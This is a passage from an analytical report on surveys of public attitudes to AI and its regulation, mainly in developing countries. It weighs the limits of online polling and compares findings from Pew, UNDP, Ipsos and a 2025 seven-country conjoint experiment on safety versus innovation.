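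Weighting can't correct an online poll that misses a whole group. If 45 percent of a country's adults are online and 80 percent of them support a rule, they make up 36 percent of all adults. The 55 percent who are offline might all oppose the rule or all support it, so true support could be anywhere from 36 to 91 percent. The real figure is unlikely to be near either end, but the online poll alone can't show where it is.

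In Pew's interviews, Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be mainly excited about AI, and that people with less education generally lean more towards concern. Online polls therefore probably make developing countries look more enthusiastic than they are. They also hide how many people have no opinion, which may be the more important error.

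Telephone interviews reach more people than online panels do. The UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, mostly by phone, between November 2024 and January 2025. The countries included several that pollsters usually skip, such as Bangladesh, the Comoros, Fiji, Kyrgyzstan and Tunisia. The UN rates countries' human development by income, education and life expectancy. In those rated low or medium, 70 percent of respondents expected AI to make them more productive, and two-thirds expected to use it for education, health or work within a year (Euronews 2025). This suggests that the optimism is not just a product of online panels, although people without a phone are still missing.

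In its face-to-face survey, Pew asked about trust in regulators but not about bans. In India 89 percent of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and in Indonesia 74 percent did. The Indian figure is hard to take literally, since only 46 percent of Indian adults had heard even a little about AI. Most of the 89 percent were probably expressing confidence in their country or its government. Poushter and colleagues likewise found that people's trust in the United States, China and the EU as regulators closely follows their general opinion of each.

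Trust in foreign regulators matters more for a capability cap than for a ban on uses, because any serious cap would depend on the United States and China. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China, though people in Indonesia and South Africa trusted China more than the United States. A treaty like MIRI's draft would at first put only those two countries in charge, the powers that publics trust least of those Pew asked about.

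Another way to get better answers is to let people learn about a subject before they give an opinion. In October 2023 Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) brought people together to discuss, among other things, how humanlike AI chatbots should be. They recorded participants' views before and after, and compared the changes with those in a control group that did not take part, to separate the effect of discussion from that of passing time. Using this method to ask people in Kenya or Bangladesh about superintelligence would help because many respondents have never heard of it.

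The largest recent effort of this kind, the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025), draws on seven rounds of online discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. That is fewer than 90 people per country on average, too few to show what Nigerians, for example, think. People without an internet connection also could not take part.

### Wanting both AI and strict rules

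Hampson and colleagues asked people whether they trusted AI and whether "my government needs to do more to regulate AI". They found no sign that the most hopeful regions wanted the least regulation, as would be expected if optimism about AI went with opposition to limits. The last column shows the minimum share of respondents who hold both views. For instance, if 76 percent trust AI and 86 percent want more regulation, the two groups add up to 162 percent, so at least 62 percent of respondents must belong to both.

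| Region | Trust AI | Want more regulation | Both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (Kenya and South Africa) | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Latin America | 59% | 80% | 39% |
| Asia-Pacific | 57% | 81% | 38% |
| Europe | 41% | 81% | 22% |
| North America | 31% | 80% | 11% |

Kenyans and South Africans trusted AI more than twice as much as North Americans did. They were also the keenest on regulation, with about half strongly agreeing that their government should do more, compared with roughly a third in every other region. Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025, *Ipsos Global Survey*) suggest that people take up new technology because they expect good government to keep it accountable, much as traffic laws made it possible for everyone to drive.

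That explanation is plausible, but the question is easy to say yes to, because survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they hear and this one mentions no trade-offs. Respondents could also take "more regulation" to mean a fund for local start-ups, a rule against face recognition or a limit on the size of models.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

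Across all seven countries, putting safety first instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of winning by 12 percentage points, from about 44 to 56 percent. The preference was equally clear for all three uses. It was strongest in the three rich countries, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. So people in developing countries lean towards safety when they have to choose, but less firmly than the answers about "more regulation" suggest.

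The two surveys also rank countries differently. In one, South Africans and Indians were the least likely of the seven publics to agree that AI "requires regulation", though most still did. In the other, South Africans and Kenyans were the most likely to want their government to do more. Kenya may account for some of the difference. A South African could also doubt that every kind of AI needs rules and still think the government has done too little about deepfakes.

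Optimism seems to weaken support for limits among individuals. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Jungherr and colleagues found that believing in AI's benefits was the best predictor of support for its military uses. If that holds outside the nine countries they studied, Nigeria's hopeful public might be more relaxed about military AI than its government's support for a treaty implies. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 21 countries, people preferred progress in AI to protecting the industries it disrupts. Google paid for that survey, and the choice was about jobs and businesses, not safety.

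Publics and governments may differ most over who should write the rules. Survey respondents in Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. The Group of 77, however, insists that countries keep the freedom to set their own policies, and India's diplomats have resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Indian and South African respondents had no clear preference between governments and companies as regulators, while Brazilians slightly preferred companies. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to other regulators where the state is less able to govern a complicated technology.

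They also found that people with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else. This result combines data from all seven countries, so it may not hold in each one. But ministers and senior officials mostly have such backgrounds, as do many of the people who answer online surveys in Lagos and Delhi.
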